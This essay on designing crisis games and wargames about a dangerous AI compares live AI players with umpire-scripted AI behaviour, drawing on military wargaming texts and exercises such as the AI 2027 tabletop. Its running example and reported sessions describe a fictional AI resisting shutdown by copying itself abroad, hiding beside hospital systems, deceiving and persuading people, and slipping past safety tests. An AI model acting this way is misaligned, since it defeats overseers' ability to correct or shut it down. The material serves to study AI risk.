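# Live AI Players and Umpire-Controlled AI in Crisis Games

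## What separates a live AI player from an umpire-controlled AI

A crisis game is an exercise in which people take assigned roles and respond, turn by turn, to an unfolding emergency. Tabletop exercises and wargames are both types of crisis game. The modern form dates to 1820s Prussia, where von Reisswitz and his son wrote rules for fighting imaginary battles. Armed forces have used such games ever since to train commanders and test plans, and businesses, emergency services and universities now run them too.

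Some crisis games are about a dangerous AI system. The AI is a role in the story, like the enemy fleet in a naval game, so no real system has to be running, but somebody has to decide what the AI does. The designer can give the role to a live AI player, a person or team, separate from the umpires, who chooses the AI's actions in pursuit of its aims. The designer can also leave it to the umpires, the staff who run the game and rule on results. An umpire-controlled AI is a scripted AI if the umpires write its actions before play, and an improvised AI if they decide them during play.

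### How a crisis game runs

Players' decisions drive a wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), an introductory guide for defence staff, requires in its working definition that players' choices affect the course of events and that events affect players' choices in turn. This excludes a round-table discussion in which nobody has to deal with the consequences of a decision.

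Before play, the umpires brief the players. *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966), a textbook for students at the US Naval War College, divides this briefing into a "general situation", which contains what everybody in the story would know, and a "special situation", which goes to one side only and covers its forces, its intelligence and the assumptions it should make. In a closed game, each side receives only what it would probably know in reality, while in an open game everyone sees everything and players must act as if they didn't. Open games need fewer rooms and staff, so designers sometimes accept the pretence.

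Each turn stands for a stretch of time in the story, perhaps an hour or a week. The players talk, agree on a plan and submit orders. The umpires work out what happens and tell each side only what it would learn, and these reports prompt the next round of orders. Between turns the umpires may also hand out injects, which are prepared news or events that arrive at a set point. McHugh likens the control group to an "all-seeing, all-knowing, strictly impartial deity", a description that is relevant when the same group also has to play one of the characters.

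The debrief follows, in which the umpires reveal hidden actions and everyone draws lessons. Skipping it loses information. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how professional wargames fail, reports one author's estimate that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless somebody collects it immediately. The figure is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but the loss matters for a hidden AI because the committee may go home with the wrong explanation if nobody asks why the AI acted as it did.

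### Choosing the AI's action and adjudicating its result

In an invented example, the data-centre game, twelve players form a government crisis committee. In turn 1 they learn that a company's AI is running on servers nobody authorised. In turn 2 they order one data centre shut down, without knowing whether the AI is also running elsewhere. What does the AI do next?

Playing out an AI's move in a crisis game involves two separate jobs. Somebody must choose an action, based on the AI's goals and information. For example, the AI might try to copy itself to a rented server abroad before the power goes off. Somebody must then adjudicate, which means deciding what results from the action. In this case, they must decide whether the copy finishes in time, which depends on the speed of the connection, the size of the files and how quickly the data centre's staff obey the government.

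Weuve and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a stage example from Carl Builder, who wrote about scenarios for RAND, a US research organisation. An actor who points a gun and pulls the trigger portrays an act of volition, but if the gun fails to fire, that is an act of nature. In the data-centre game, the attempt to copy is an act of volition and a dropped connection is an act of nature.

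The two methods differ in whether a player or an umpire chooses the AI's actions. Under both, umpires usually decide what those actions achieve. A live AI player who writes "I copy myself abroad" has only attempted it, and waits for a ruling just as the committee waits to hear whether anyone has cut the power.

When umpires both choose the AI's actions and rule on the results, the two jobs are easy to confuse. Suppose the umpires announce at the start of turn 3 that the AI has escaped to a server abroad. The announcement combines a choice (the AI tried to leave) with a ruling (it succeeded), and a player who finds it implausible cannot tell which to dispute. An umpire and a live AI player also differ in what they know. McHugh wants the control staff to have complete intelligence about whatever they control, so an umpire choosing for the AI has probably read the committee's orders and must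 ignore anything the AI could not have found out. In a closed game, a live AI player never sees those orders.

### Free and rigid umpiring

Military gamers have long argued about how umpires should reach their rulings. McHugh illustrates three methods with a submarine commander who manoeuvres skilfully into position and fires a torpedo at a destroyer. Under free umpiring, the umpire uses professional judgement and rules a hit because the approach was skilful. Under rigid umpiring, the umpire looks up the odds, finds an 80% chance of a hit, and rolls dice or uses another chance device. Semirigid umpiring uses the same roll but lets the director overrule a miss if the commander deserved a hit or if sinking the destroyer would make a better game. The UK Ministry of Defence adds a consensual method, in which players and adjudicators settle the result by collective opinion.

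Both methods have drawbacks. In *War Gamers' Handbook*, a later guide for Naval War College staff, Burns compares rigid adjudication to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show. Fixed rules leave less room for the umpire's bias, while judgement copes better with the unexpected. Rules can also be slow to apply. According to McHugh, three minutes of action in a naval game before the Second World War often took more than thirty minutes to evaluate by hand. McHugh also gives the standard warning about judgement, from the Japanese navy's rehearsal of the battle of Midway. The umpires sometimes overruled the results the rules had produced, always in Japan's favour, and the planners came away too confident.

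Rigid umpiring needs numbers, and McHugh's came from past engagements, tests and exercises. A designer has far less evidence about whether an AI can persuade a night-shift technician to leave a server on. Most rulings in a game like the data-centre one will therefore depend on someone's judgement, whoever plays the AI.

McHugh uses a separate pair of terms for how players' decisions are made, and they are easy to confuse with the terms for umpiring. In a "free-play" game, players make decisions as they would in the real world. In a "rigid-play" game, predetermined doctrines and decision rules produce every decision, as in a computer simulation. Many games combine free play with rigid umpiring. For example, a commander chooses when to fire a torpedo, and dice determine whether it hits. Similarly, umpires can rule entirely from tables when the AI player is live, or entirely by judgement when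 it is scripted.

### One-sided and two-sided games

The choice between a live AI player and an umpire-controlled AI resembles an older military distinction between two-sided and one-sided games. In a two-sided game, two teams of players oppose each other. In one kind of one-sided game, a single team of players faces forces that the control group operates. (McHugh also uses the term for exercises with no opponent, such as a resupply operation against the clock.) Gamers' team colours still reflect this distinction. Weuve and colleagues explain that players always make up Blue, the friendly side, whereas Red, the opponent, may consist of players or belong to the control staff.

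McHugh did not think one-sided games were true games because, he wrote, they have "no enemy to counter every move, to exploit fully every mistake". A control group playing the opposition uses the game to teach rather than trying to win. McHugh's view follows a tradition at the Naval War College, where Captain William McCarty Little argued in 1912 that the power of the wargame lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

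Yet McHugh saw a use for the one-sided design, which lets the control group put players in a situation that will expose the weak points in their plans. A live opponent may never test those weak points, or may blunder so early that the players learn little. Burns keeps the same distinction and says that designers use a control-run opponent mainly to promote learning. So the disagreement is more about whether an opponent should try to beat the players or show them something the designer already knows than about which design is better.

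The data-centre game has two sides with a live AI player and one with an umpire-controlled AI, or three and two if the company gets its own team. The distinction depends on who actually chooses the AI's actions, which can change during play. Weuve and colleagues list, among other failures, the controller who plays Red, forgets that he works for the control staff, and either "goes native" or starts playing to win when he should not. An umpire who does this becomes a rival to the committee while keeping the power to rule on his own moves. Conversely, if a person playing the AI receives instructions from the umpires every turn, the AI is umpire-controlled even though someone else sits in its chair.

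### From a fixed script to an independent player

Several methods fall between a script and a free opponent. The table lists them with invented examples of what the AI does after the committee orders the shutdown.

| Method | Who settles the AI's action | What happens in the data-centre game |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Umpires, before play | A copy of the AI appears at a second site in turn 3, whatever the committee ordered in turn 2 |
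| Branching script | Umpires, before play, with one continuation for each choice they foresee | If the committee shut a site down, a copy appears elsewhere; if it only watched, the AI stays quiet |
| Table | Umpires list actions and odds, then roll during play | On 1 to 3 the AI tries to copy itself, on 4 or 5 it hides, on 6 it contacts the company |
| Improvised AI | Umpires, during play | The umpires read the order, discuss what this AI would want, and decide that it contacts the company |
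| Live AI player | A separate player, during play | The player learns that one site is about to go dark and decides whether to run, hide or bargain |

AI crisis games vary widely in who or what controls the AI. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the AI follows a script. In Intelligence Rising, umpires control it during play, and in the AI Futures Project's game, a player does.

Few games stay on one row throughout. A branching script covers only the orders that its author foresaw. If the committee ignores the data centre and arrests the company's chief executive, the script may have no branch for that, and the umpires must either improvise or steer the players back. The UK Ministry of Defence advises against steering. It wants control staff to let an open-ended story develop, and warns that too many predetermined events constrain the players' decisions.

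The rows are ordered from less to more independence for whoever chooses the AI's actions, not by quality. A live AI player who settles on a plan before the game and then ignores everything the committee does is less responsive than a well-made set of branches.

### Five criteria for comparing the methods

**Adaptiveness** is how far the AI's next action depends on what the other players have just done. A simple test is to ask whether the AI would act differently in turn 3 if a player had given a different order in turn 2. Under a fixed script it would not. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the adversarial element perhaps the key characteristic of wargaming, and it lists thinking, adaptive opponents among the usual ways to supply it. Scheduling can also reduce adaptiveness. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, in an essay appended to the study by Weuve and colleagues, describes directors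 who skip story time to reach the next phase on schedule. Umpires then have to assume what the players would have decided in between, so the umpires end up writing the story themselves.

**Surprise** is an event that the players did not expect. It has three sources, which feel alike to players. The first is an opponent's choice, as when the live AI player notices that the committee forgot a backup site and moves there. The second is a twist the designer wrote weeks earlier, such as an engineer at the company secretly helping the AI. The third is a dice roll, as when the shutdown order fails on a one-in-six chance. Weuve and colleagues point out that what looks to players like an act of nature may come from a random table or from a deliberate decision by the control staff, and players cannot tell which.

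An opponent's choice, a scripted twist and a dice roll differ in what the committee can learn from them in the debrief. An opponent has reasons for its choice, so the committee can ask for them and work out whether it should have seen the move coming. A twist reflects the designer's idea of what makes AI dangerous, which may be sound but was fixed before anyone played. A roll reflects the odds, and is informative only if somebody had grounds for them.

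The best-known example of a surprise by an opponent came in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise. Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, recounts in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* how Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper, commanding the weaker side, quickly sank 19 American ships. The general commanding the US forces in the game drew tactical lessons from the defeat and later set up more than 20 red teams, groups whose job is to challenge their own side's plans. This is only one case, and a controversial one, but it shows that an opponent's choice can give the losers a method to study.

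**Reproducibility** is how closely umpires can repeat the AI's part with a new group of players. The UK Ministry of Defence states that wargames are not reproducible, because different people choose differently and chance intervenes. That is true of a game as a whole, but umpires can repeat a scripted AI's part by giving each new committee the same script word for word. Full repetition is possible only when rules make every decision. McHugh describes a computer simulation, Carmonette, that ran one tank battle perhaps 50 times, then changed the characteristics of one side's tanks and ran the series again, so that analysts could compare the two spreads of casualties. Reproducibility also depends on the size of the game. Nagle notes that organisers can easily reset and rerun a small game, while a large, choreographed one is hard to stage twice.

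**Workload** covers the staff a method needs, their preparation and their effort during play. These should be counted separately, because methods shift work between them as much as they add or remove it. A branching script takes evenings to write before the game, while improvisation takes the umpires' attention during play, when they have least to spare. A live AI player needs briefing, usually a separate room, and a channel for secret orders. McHugh warns that even a modest game takes a great deal of time, though less per game if the organisers reuse the rules. Improvising the AI gives an umpire who also rules on everyone's orders a second role. Weuve and colleagues list both too few controllers and controllers distracted by a second role as failures.

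**Player learning** is the knowledge or skill that players gain from a game. McHugh distinguishes between gaining experience in making decisions and gaining information for making them, and advises designers to aim mainly at one. A committee can gain experience in deciding under pressure even if the AI behaves implausibly, but what it learns about AI may then be false, for example that one shutdown order would stop a real AI. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that any game that overstates or understates the consequences of an event teaches false lessons, and that people remember games well.

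## Giving the AI to a live player or team

A live AI player goes through the same turn as everyone else, but mostly out of the other players' sight. The umpires must carry information between rooms and judge at each step how much of it would reach the AI.

### A turn from the AI player's side

In the data-centre game, the umpires privately brief the AI player on the AI's goals and powers before play. Suppose the AI's goal is to keep running, and it has a second copy at a backup site and can read the company's e-mail. In turn 2, the committee orders the main data centre shut down.

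The umpires first work out what the AI would learn of this. It has no microphone in the committee's room, so the player hears none of the discussion. But the company's lawyers forward the order to the site manager in an e-mail that the AI can read. The umpires therefore hand the player a short note saying that the site will lose power today on the government's orders. If the committee had sent an official to the site in person, the player would have learned nothing until the site lost power.

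The player then chooses actions, some open and some secret. For example, the AI might openly message the company's engineers, offering to help with an orderly shutdown, while secretly starting to copy itself to a rented server abroad. Some games require a mix, such as one tabletop game about competition in AI that gives every actor two actions a round and requires one of them to be public. This rule stops a hidden AI from dropping out of the story, though a real AI wouldn't have to act publicly.

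Players negotiate before they submit orders. If another player has the role of the company's chief executive, the AI player can offer a deal, such as finishing a valuable product by Monday if the site stays on over the weekend. The executive's player chooses whether to accept, stall or tell the committee, so the umpires don't need to roll dice for the response. No one plays the night-shift technician, so an umpire has to speak for him and decide whether he gives in. The AI may also write to people under a false name, in which case the umpires deliver the message without revealing who sent it.

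A usable order states the action, the means and the purpose. The AI player might write, "Copy the model to the server abroad over the site's main connection, starting now, so that a copy survives. If this fails, the backup site stays silent." The purpose helps the umpires handle events the order doesn't cover. It also gives everyone a written record of the AI's reasoning for the debrief.

The last step is the ruling. If the files total 10 terabytes and the connection carries 2 gigabits a second, the copy needs a little over 11 hours. The umpires judge that the staff will take between 8 and 13 hours to cut the power, so they roll a die and add seven to set the time. The copy finishes only on a 5 or a 6. They roll a 3, and the site loses power after ten hours with about a tenth of the files still to send.

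Each side gets its own report. The AI player, who still has the backup site, learns that the connection was lost. The committee learns that the shutdown worked and that a technician noticed unusually heavy outgoing traffic beforehand. That clue comes from the AI player's choice of the fast connection, not from anything written in advance, and a slower route might have left no trace. In turn 3 the committee can ask where the traffic was going, and the AI player has to decide whether to try again before the committee finds out.

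### The AI Futures Project exercise

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors until they surpass humans by the end of 2027. The group also built a crisis game around the scenario. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance publicly listed one session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, with roles for the US government, a leading AI company's management and safety team, China, the press and public, and "the AIs themselves". The umpire, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, using dice when the outcome is uncertain. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and represents one to three months.

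Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in one session and described it in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The players representing the US president and his chief of staff sat across from Adler, and a man on his left represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and Adler's character grew more capable each round, including at training even more powerful AIs.

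Adler began by rolling dice to determine his character's values. The game's designers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as their makers want, so the AI might or might not share human values. Adler's roll was bad for the humans. His AI wasn't evil, but he had to choose its survival when that conflicted with what was right for humanity.

Dice set the AI's goals, and Adler decided how to pursue them. Rolling for the goals makes them harder for the other players to guess. If the AI turned on its makers in every session, experienced players would shut it down in the first round. They would be right, but only because they knew the pattern from earlier sessions. When the AI may be friendly, they have to look for signs of its goals, and they may lose its help if they shut it down.

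Another participant played two variants of the exercise. In one, the US government was much more worried about AI and more competent than the participant expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had that worry and competence instead, and the AIs won easily.

The participant explained the difference mostly by bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. When it proposed a pause, China gained from almost any deal, because the alternative was to lose the race. When China proposed one, it had nothing to offer in return, because neither the American government nor the leading company was afraid of an AI takeover. Even Brazil, a trading partner, wouldn't back the Chinese proposal because it feared opposing the Americans. China also had little time, since the story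 began only about nine months before AI far surpassed humans. One person from the project still thought China could have played more boldly.

Little of that explanation concerns the AI player, so the two outcomes are not a good measure of how dangerous the AI was. The variants gave governments different attitudes, and in this exercise the AI player also draws new goals for the AI each session, which can be friendly, hostile or mixed. Two sessions are too few to separate the effects of these differences, but they do show that a live AI player can lose badly when the humans coordinate early.

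In the game where China was worried, the AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided. A scripted AI could have escaped detection in the same way only if whoever wrote the script had thought of it beforehand.

AIs also fought each other in that game, and no dice roll was needed to start a rebellion. One of the AI's goals was to follow a published specification of how OpenAI's models should behave. The players took this to mean that the AI should put principles such as human rights first and then obey its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives to a model. Different operators wrote different instructions, so AIs that followed them faithfully came into conflict. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered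 a great deal who physically controlled the computers and could write the system prompt.

The AIs achieved much of what they did by persuading people. Once every important person had an AI adviser, the AIs could use any quarrel between humans to advance their own goal, and people under their influence rewrote the specification to suit the AIs' values. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. This doubt is partly about how the game decides whether persuasion succeeds. If an AI player persuades another player, the game has at least tested one human's arguments on another human, but if the umpires rule that the AI has won over a ministry, the result reflects how persuasive they assume AI to be. Whoever records the game should note which of these happened.

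### The Endgame

D. Scott Phoenix's game *The Endgame* gave the AI to a team. About 40 people attended a preview in Berkeley, California, and formed factions that included OpenAI, the American and Chinese governments, "Capital" and "The Public". Three people played a faction called "The AI". Over three rounds the factions announced actions and made deals, and Phoenix, as umpire, decided what happened.

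Some players were unsure whether the AI faction was an autonomous superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, or criminals misusing powerful models whose safeguards they had removed. A government can arrest criminals, bribe them or cut off their access, but none of that works on a program that runs without them. The two also differ in what they know and how fast they can act. A committee's uncertainty about which one it faces may be a fair part of the puzzle, but the AI players and the umpires need to agree on the answer before the first turn.

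A game designer who took part later proposed a fix for the next version. "The Public" would play any human hackers, and the AI faction would play only AIs. There would be no autonomous superintelligence at the start. The AI players would mostly watch at first. As the companies trained better models, they would gain powers such as breaking into computers, persuading people and acquiring money. Only the AI players and the umpires would know how far those powers had grown. Adler's role grew in a similar way, but he had a part to play from the first round. The proposal would leave three players mostly watching for the first of three rounds, a third of the game.

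*The Endgame* also had no resource system, so the rules didn't limit in advance how much a faction could do in a turn. A company could announce a new model and China could announce a cyberattack, subject to the umpire's discretion. This makes the rules quick to teach. But one person who had played both this game and the AI Futures exercise complained that in both, the umpire had too little time to judge creative strategies properly. This problem affects an AI faction more than most factions, because its best moves are likely to be ones nobody has prepared for.

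### Playing something smarter than a human

The main objection to a live AI player is that no human can plan as well as a system smarter than humans. Adler conceded this, writing that his plans were "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up". If the committee in the data-centre game finds every copy of the AI and wins, it has beaten a person with limited time each turn. A much smarter AI might have escaped in a way that person never thought of.

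The objection is weaker when the AI wins. If an ordinary person can get past the committee's defences, a smarter system presumably could too. This holds only if the umpires ruled realistically, because a generous ruling can make a poor plan succeed. So a designer can learn more from a live AI player's victories than from its defeats, provided someone outside the game checks the rulings behind those victories.

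In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Sullivan (2024) draws on nine US wargames in which he led the enemy side. He argues that the enemy's advantage comes from practice, because its players fight the same imaginary war again and again while most of those opposite them are trying their plans for the first time. Sullivan quotes General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on a red team that had studied the United States for 20 years and "just ran rings around us". With similar practice, an AI player who returns for a fifth session would also be a harder opponent.

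Sullivan's enemy commanders also rely on knowledge of the real adversary's equipment, its doctrine and how it has trained and fought. An AI player has no such record of a superintelligence. They can study how existing systems behave, but beyond that they have to extrapolate, and practice may only make them better at playing one guess. The problem affects human roles as well. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame*, an adaptation of the AI Futures exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, came with the warning that the game was only as good as its players' ability to model their characters. But an animal campaigner playing a food company can at least ask someone who works for one.

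Designers have proposed several ways to narrow the gap, and each one imitates a different part of being smarter.

The simplest option is to give the AI to a team. In *The Treacherous Turn* (2023), a tabletop role-playing game, all the players together portray a single AI. *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, the post announcing the game, explains that they scheme against humans whom the umpire controls. Several people notice more openings than one person does, and they catch each other's mistakes. The format also reverses the usual roles in a crisis game, because the players practise being the AI and the umpire has to improvise the government's response. In the data-centre game, the designer could instead keep the committee as it is and give the AI to three players, perhaps including an expert in network security, though they could still miss openings that no human would see.

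Giving the AI's players extra time can imitate the AI's speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, suggested in *Two AI risk related game design ideas* that players acting as the AI could pause the game at any moment to talk and question the umpire. The faster the AI runs, the more it could do in an instant of story time, even a year's research. This suits a game in which everyone plays the AI, but if there is a committee in the next room, each pause keeps twelve people waiting. A less disruptive version is to give the AI team the situation report an hour early, or let it keep planning while the committee eats lunch.

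Kokotajlo proposed "undo" tokens to imitate better judgement. The AI's players try something, see it go wrong and spend a token to take it back, as if the AI had foreseen the failure and never tried. They earn another token each time the AI improves itself. In the data-centre game, the AI player whose copy failed after ten hours could take back the attempt and hide instead, and the technician would never see the traffic. This works only if the umpires settle the AI's action before they tell the committee anything. The players also need to think of a better action to replace the one they took back.

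Kokotajlo's other game idea is a version of *StarCraft*, a computer strategy game, in which a player can build a supercomputer that brings in a more skilled player. The newcomer may share the builder's aim or may win only if everyone else loses, and only the newcomer knows which. The newcomer can also summon an even better player. The format recreates the temptation to rely on a helper who can outplay you. Organizers of a crisis game could borrow the idea by recruiting the strongest available player for the AI, but we can learn little about the gap between humans and a superintelligence from the gap between a good player and an excellent one.

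Another suggestion is to let an online crowd play the AI. Hundreds of people could investigate different options at once and process more information than the human factions. The person who proposed this had not tried it. Members of the crowd might leak plans or pursue conflicting goals, and in the debrief the committee would have no single person to ask why the AI did what it did.

An actual AI system could also play the role, although it would then no longer be a live AI player. *Playing the Adversary*, from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a trial in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an invented Arctic crisis. The system behaved coherently and put realistic pressure on the allies through ambiguity, economic coercion and deniable operations. It was weak on the psychology of leaders, friction within institutions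 and volatile personal decisions. Those weaknesses might matter less when the character is a machine, but the trial didn't test that. Nor does the system's coherence show that it could outthink all the other players.

All these devices are limited to improving on ideas that a person or an existing system can produce. The AI player can avoid this limit by stating an aim without a method, such as "keep a copy running without being noticed", and the umpires then decide whether an AI this capable would manage it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game that ended with reasoning of this kind. The participants, who included well-known AI thinkers and former officials, saw the AI go rogue and unplugged the world's servers. This took a few months, and by then a very smart AI was hiding on a few computers. The participants largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre everyone, whether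 by deceiving people, by hacking or by some method they would never think of.

Granting the AI success without a plan allows for the possibility that a superintelligence would surprise us, but the game's result then comes from participants' beliefs about superintelligence, which the game hasn't tested. Someone who doubted that a few hidden computers could defeat the world would have no reason to change their mind, though people who already believed it would now have a vivid memory of it happening in the game.

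A designer can reduce this problem by asking the player for only part of a plan. The AI player in the data-centre game might have to say whom the AI approaches and what it spends, but not which words it uses. "Persuade the night-shift technician to leave one server on" is specific enough for the umpires to set odds and for the committee to argue about them afterwards, but "Find a way to survive" is too vague. The less the player has to specify, the more the umpires' assumptions decide the game, and the more important it is to write those assumptions down.

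Together, the replies answer the objection well for an AI that is about as clever as a skilled person, only faster and more numerous, but poorly for a superintelligence. A live AI player is therefore most informative early in a crisis, when the AI still has to hide, bargain and choose whom to trust. Even then, a strategy that never comes up in play may be possible. When a reader suggested some strategies that hadn't occurred in the AI Futures Project's games, a member of the project agreed that they were plausible and acknowledged that the players might have lacked imagination.

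### One player for many AIs

A company can run thousands or millions of copies of the same model, each with its own instructions. If one player speaks for all of them, they share a single will and memory. In the data-centre game, a copy at the backup site would know what happened at the main site even if no message had passed between them. No copy could refuse to help another or report it to the committee.

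After the game in which the AIs fought each other, one reader objected that a handful of factions was a severe simplification, because they expected a future with thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals. A participant replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In that game, the copies in OpenAI's data centres, which had nearly identical instructions, made up 20% of all AIs at first and a little over half at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. One to four main AI factions, plus a background of minor ones, was therefore a reasonable approximation.

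The reply is convincing if power is that concentrated and copies within a company do cooperate. But the percentages come from the game's own assumptions, so they show only that the simplification was consistent with the story, not that it is true of the world. The simplification becomes less safe when the public can use the most advanced models, as happened during one phase of the same game. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome, but the players thought those AIs might have changed it if there had been a pause.

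The number of AI players needed depends on how many separate decisions the AIs have to make, not on how many copies exist. Ten thousand copies with the same instructions need only one player if they can talk to each other, while two copies that cannot talk need two players or a team that splits up. Kokotajlo suggested splitting the team by having the umpire take some of the AI's players into another room to represent the copies that have lost contact. In the data-centre game, one player could take the backup site and another the copy abroad, each guessing what the other will do. If the company's AI and a rival's AI have conflicting instructions, they need separate players from the start. The umpires can play minor AIs.

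### Faults in a live AI player, and their signs

Some players turn the AI into a theatrical villain. They threaten the committee when staying silent would serve the AI better, or cause a blackout because it makes a good scene. The clearest sign of this is an action that doesn't serve the AI's stated aim. A commenter on Kokotajlo's ideas warned that role-playing games tend to drift towards human-like characters and entertaining plots, especially when nobody knows what a real AI would do. Giving the AI a concrete and slightly odd aim helps prevent this. In the starter scenario of *The Treacherous Turn*, the AI scores points for expressions of human happiness, so its players can do plenty of harm but have no reason to gloat.

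The AI player's manner also matters. Sullivan wants an enemy commander who keeps the other side alert and explains the logic of the enemy's actions with tact and good humour. He writes that a commander who can't do this can "completely scuttle the game". An AI player who uses the debrief to boast about winning has the same effect, because the committee stops asking questions.

A passive player is harder to spot, since waiting may be the AI's best strategy. In their orders, a patient AI player writes down what they are waiting for, such as the end of an inspection, and uses the time to gather information or money, while a player who has run out of ideas writes "continue to observe" three turns in a row. Sometimes the role itself causes the passivity. An early version of *The Endgame* had European Union players, who apparently had little to do, and the preview left that faction out. A designer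 can't drop the AI from a game about a dangerous AI, so its player needs real choices from the first turn, even if the AI is still weak.

Secrets can leak when an umpire hurries to the AI player's room just after the committee issues an order, or when somebody reads a note over another person's shoulder. A sign of a leak is a committee order that uses information the committee never received, such as an order to inspect the backup site before anyone has mentioned one. Players also give away their own secrets. In another game about the race to build advanced AI, the player in charge of Alphabet, Google's parent company, broke an American-led agreement by continuing its research and then disclosed this to everyone. The umpire thought afterwards that Alphabet would have kept the work secret, but it was too late to hide it. Written orders reduce the risk because the umpires can consider who would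 see an action before the room hears about it.

Strategies that exploit the rules look like brilliant play at first. If renting a server counts as one action and nobody has set a limit, the AI player may rent 500 in one order. If the committee can never respond once it has submitted its orders, the AI player may save every risky move until then. The committee learns nothing about AI from these plans because they depend on gaps in the rules. But losing players also call good moves cheating. Sullivan reports that US teams often dismiss an enemy's success by saying that it "would never happen" or that the enemy cheated. One way to tell the difference is to describe the plan to an engineer who has never seen the rules. If she thinks it might work, the committee has found a weakness in its defences. If she objects to something the rules ignore, such as the price of 500 servers, the umpires have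 found a gap in the rules.

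## Writing the AI's behaviour in advance

A script avoids most of these faults. The author settles all of the AI's actions before the players arrive, so nobody playing the AI can leak a secret, gloat over a victory or rent 500 servers. But the author has to predict what a committee of players will do, perhaps weeks ahead and without having met them.

### From the decision back to the AI

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), US guidance on running exercises, tells emergency planners to set objectives first and then choose a scenario that will test them. The objectives should be specific enough to measure. In its example, city staff must put out a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of first hearing about it. Starting instead with a story in which the AI escapes, spreads and seizes something important tends to produce a good plot that leaves the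 committee with little to do.

Suppose the designer of the data-centre game wants to know whether the committee will cut the power to a site that other people depend on when the committee isn't sure the AI is there. The designer can work backwards from that decision to the rest of the script. Somebody has to depend on the site, so it hosts a hospital's patient records. The AI has to be there, so it must have copied itself across by turn 2. The committee should suspect this without knowing it, so the evidence has to be ambiguous, for example a slowdown that a software update could also explain. The AI also needs a reason to pick this site. A computer that nobody dares to switch off is a good hiding place, and an AI that reads the company's e-mail could have found out about the hospital.

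The umpires will need to know the AI's reasons as soon as somebody does something unforeseen, and the committee will ask about them in the debrief. Authors may leave them out because the players never see them during play. The Homeland Security guidance includes a "ground truth" document, which records the details that must stay consistent throughout. For a hidden AI, this could be a single page listing where each copy runs, what it can read, what its goals are and when it learns of each government move.

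Authors can base some of this behaviour on real sequences of actions from the AI incidents documented in 2026. An account of an incident may also show what the operators noticed and how long they took to notice it. Those delays are worth keeping, because much of a committee's difficulty comes from hearing about things late. However, recorded incidents leave out any AI behaviour that nobody detected, and players who follow the news may recognise the case and simply repeat what the real operators did. Changing the setting while keeping the order of events makes the case harder to recognise, but the undetected behaviour is still missing.

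### Writing an inject

Emergency planners record an exercise's scripted events, called injects, in a master scenario events list, a timeline that pairs each inject with the response its author expects from the players. Renger, Wakelee and colleagues (2009), in *Steps in writing an effective Master Scenario Events List*, call this list the blueprint of an exercise. Injects should both test the exercise's objectives and keep play moving, but Renger and colleagues found little guidance on how to write them.

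Massachusetts offers a blank *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*. The table shows the form's main fields, filled in for the hospital decision.

| Field | Entry for the data-centre game |
|---|---|
| Objective | Decide whether to cut the power to a site that a hospital depends on |
| Expected time | Turn 2, ten minutes in |
| Who delivers it, and how | An umpire playing the hospital's IT manager, by telephone |
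| Recipient | The health minister |
| Event | Overnight, the AI copied itself to the computers that host the hospital's records |
| Inject | "Our records have been slow since two this morning. The hosting company blames an update." |
| Expected action | The minister tells the committee, which asks whether the AI could be there |
| Expected outcome | The committee chooses between an immediate shutdown and a delay to move the records |

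The form has separate boxes for the event, which is what the AI did, and the inject, which is the only part that reaches a player. This is useful when the AI is hidden. An author who doesn't separate them may tell players that the AI is on the hospital's computers, which removes the uncertainty that made the decision hard. Weuve and colleagues consider overly specific information a fault in a scenario, because real decision-makers wouldn't have it and because it directs players towards a particular action.

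The expected action is only a prediction, and the minister might decide that a slow computer is not worth mentioning. For such cases, the Homeland Security guidance suggests that the umpires hold contingency injects in reserve to prompt the players. For example, the hospital could call again, this time asking for the head of the committee.

A contingency inject brings players back to the decision the author planned, while a branch continues from what they did instead. If the committee has missed a clue, a second phone call from the hospital is fair. If it has understood the clue and decided to arrest the chief executive, another call would deny it that choice, so the author needs a branch.

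### How many branches a script needs

Suppose the committee has two options in each of three turns, and the author writes a separate continuation for every sequence of choices. Turn 1 needs two texts, and each text leads to two more in the next turn, so the total is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. With four options a turn, the total is 4 + 16 + 64 = 84, of which any one committee would read only three. In general, *k* options in each of *n* turns need *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ texts, so a fourth turn with four options would add another 256.

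Writers of interactive fiction face the same problem. In *Standard Patterns in Choice-Based Games*, Ashwell (2015) uses the term "time cave" for a story that keeps branching and hardly ever rejoins, and notes that most players miss much of it even after several attempts. In another pattern, "branch and bottleneck", the paths separate but regularly come back together.

A crisis game's designer can make paths rejoin by sorting each turn's possible outcomes into a few states and writing one continuation for each. With three states per turn, a three-turn game needs 9 continuations, and each extra turn adds 3 more, however many options the players have. The designer also needs rules for which state each order leads to. With four possible orders per turn, the first turn needs 4 rules and each later turn needs 12 (three states times four orders), for a total of 28 over three turns. Each rule takes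 a line, while a continuation may take a page.

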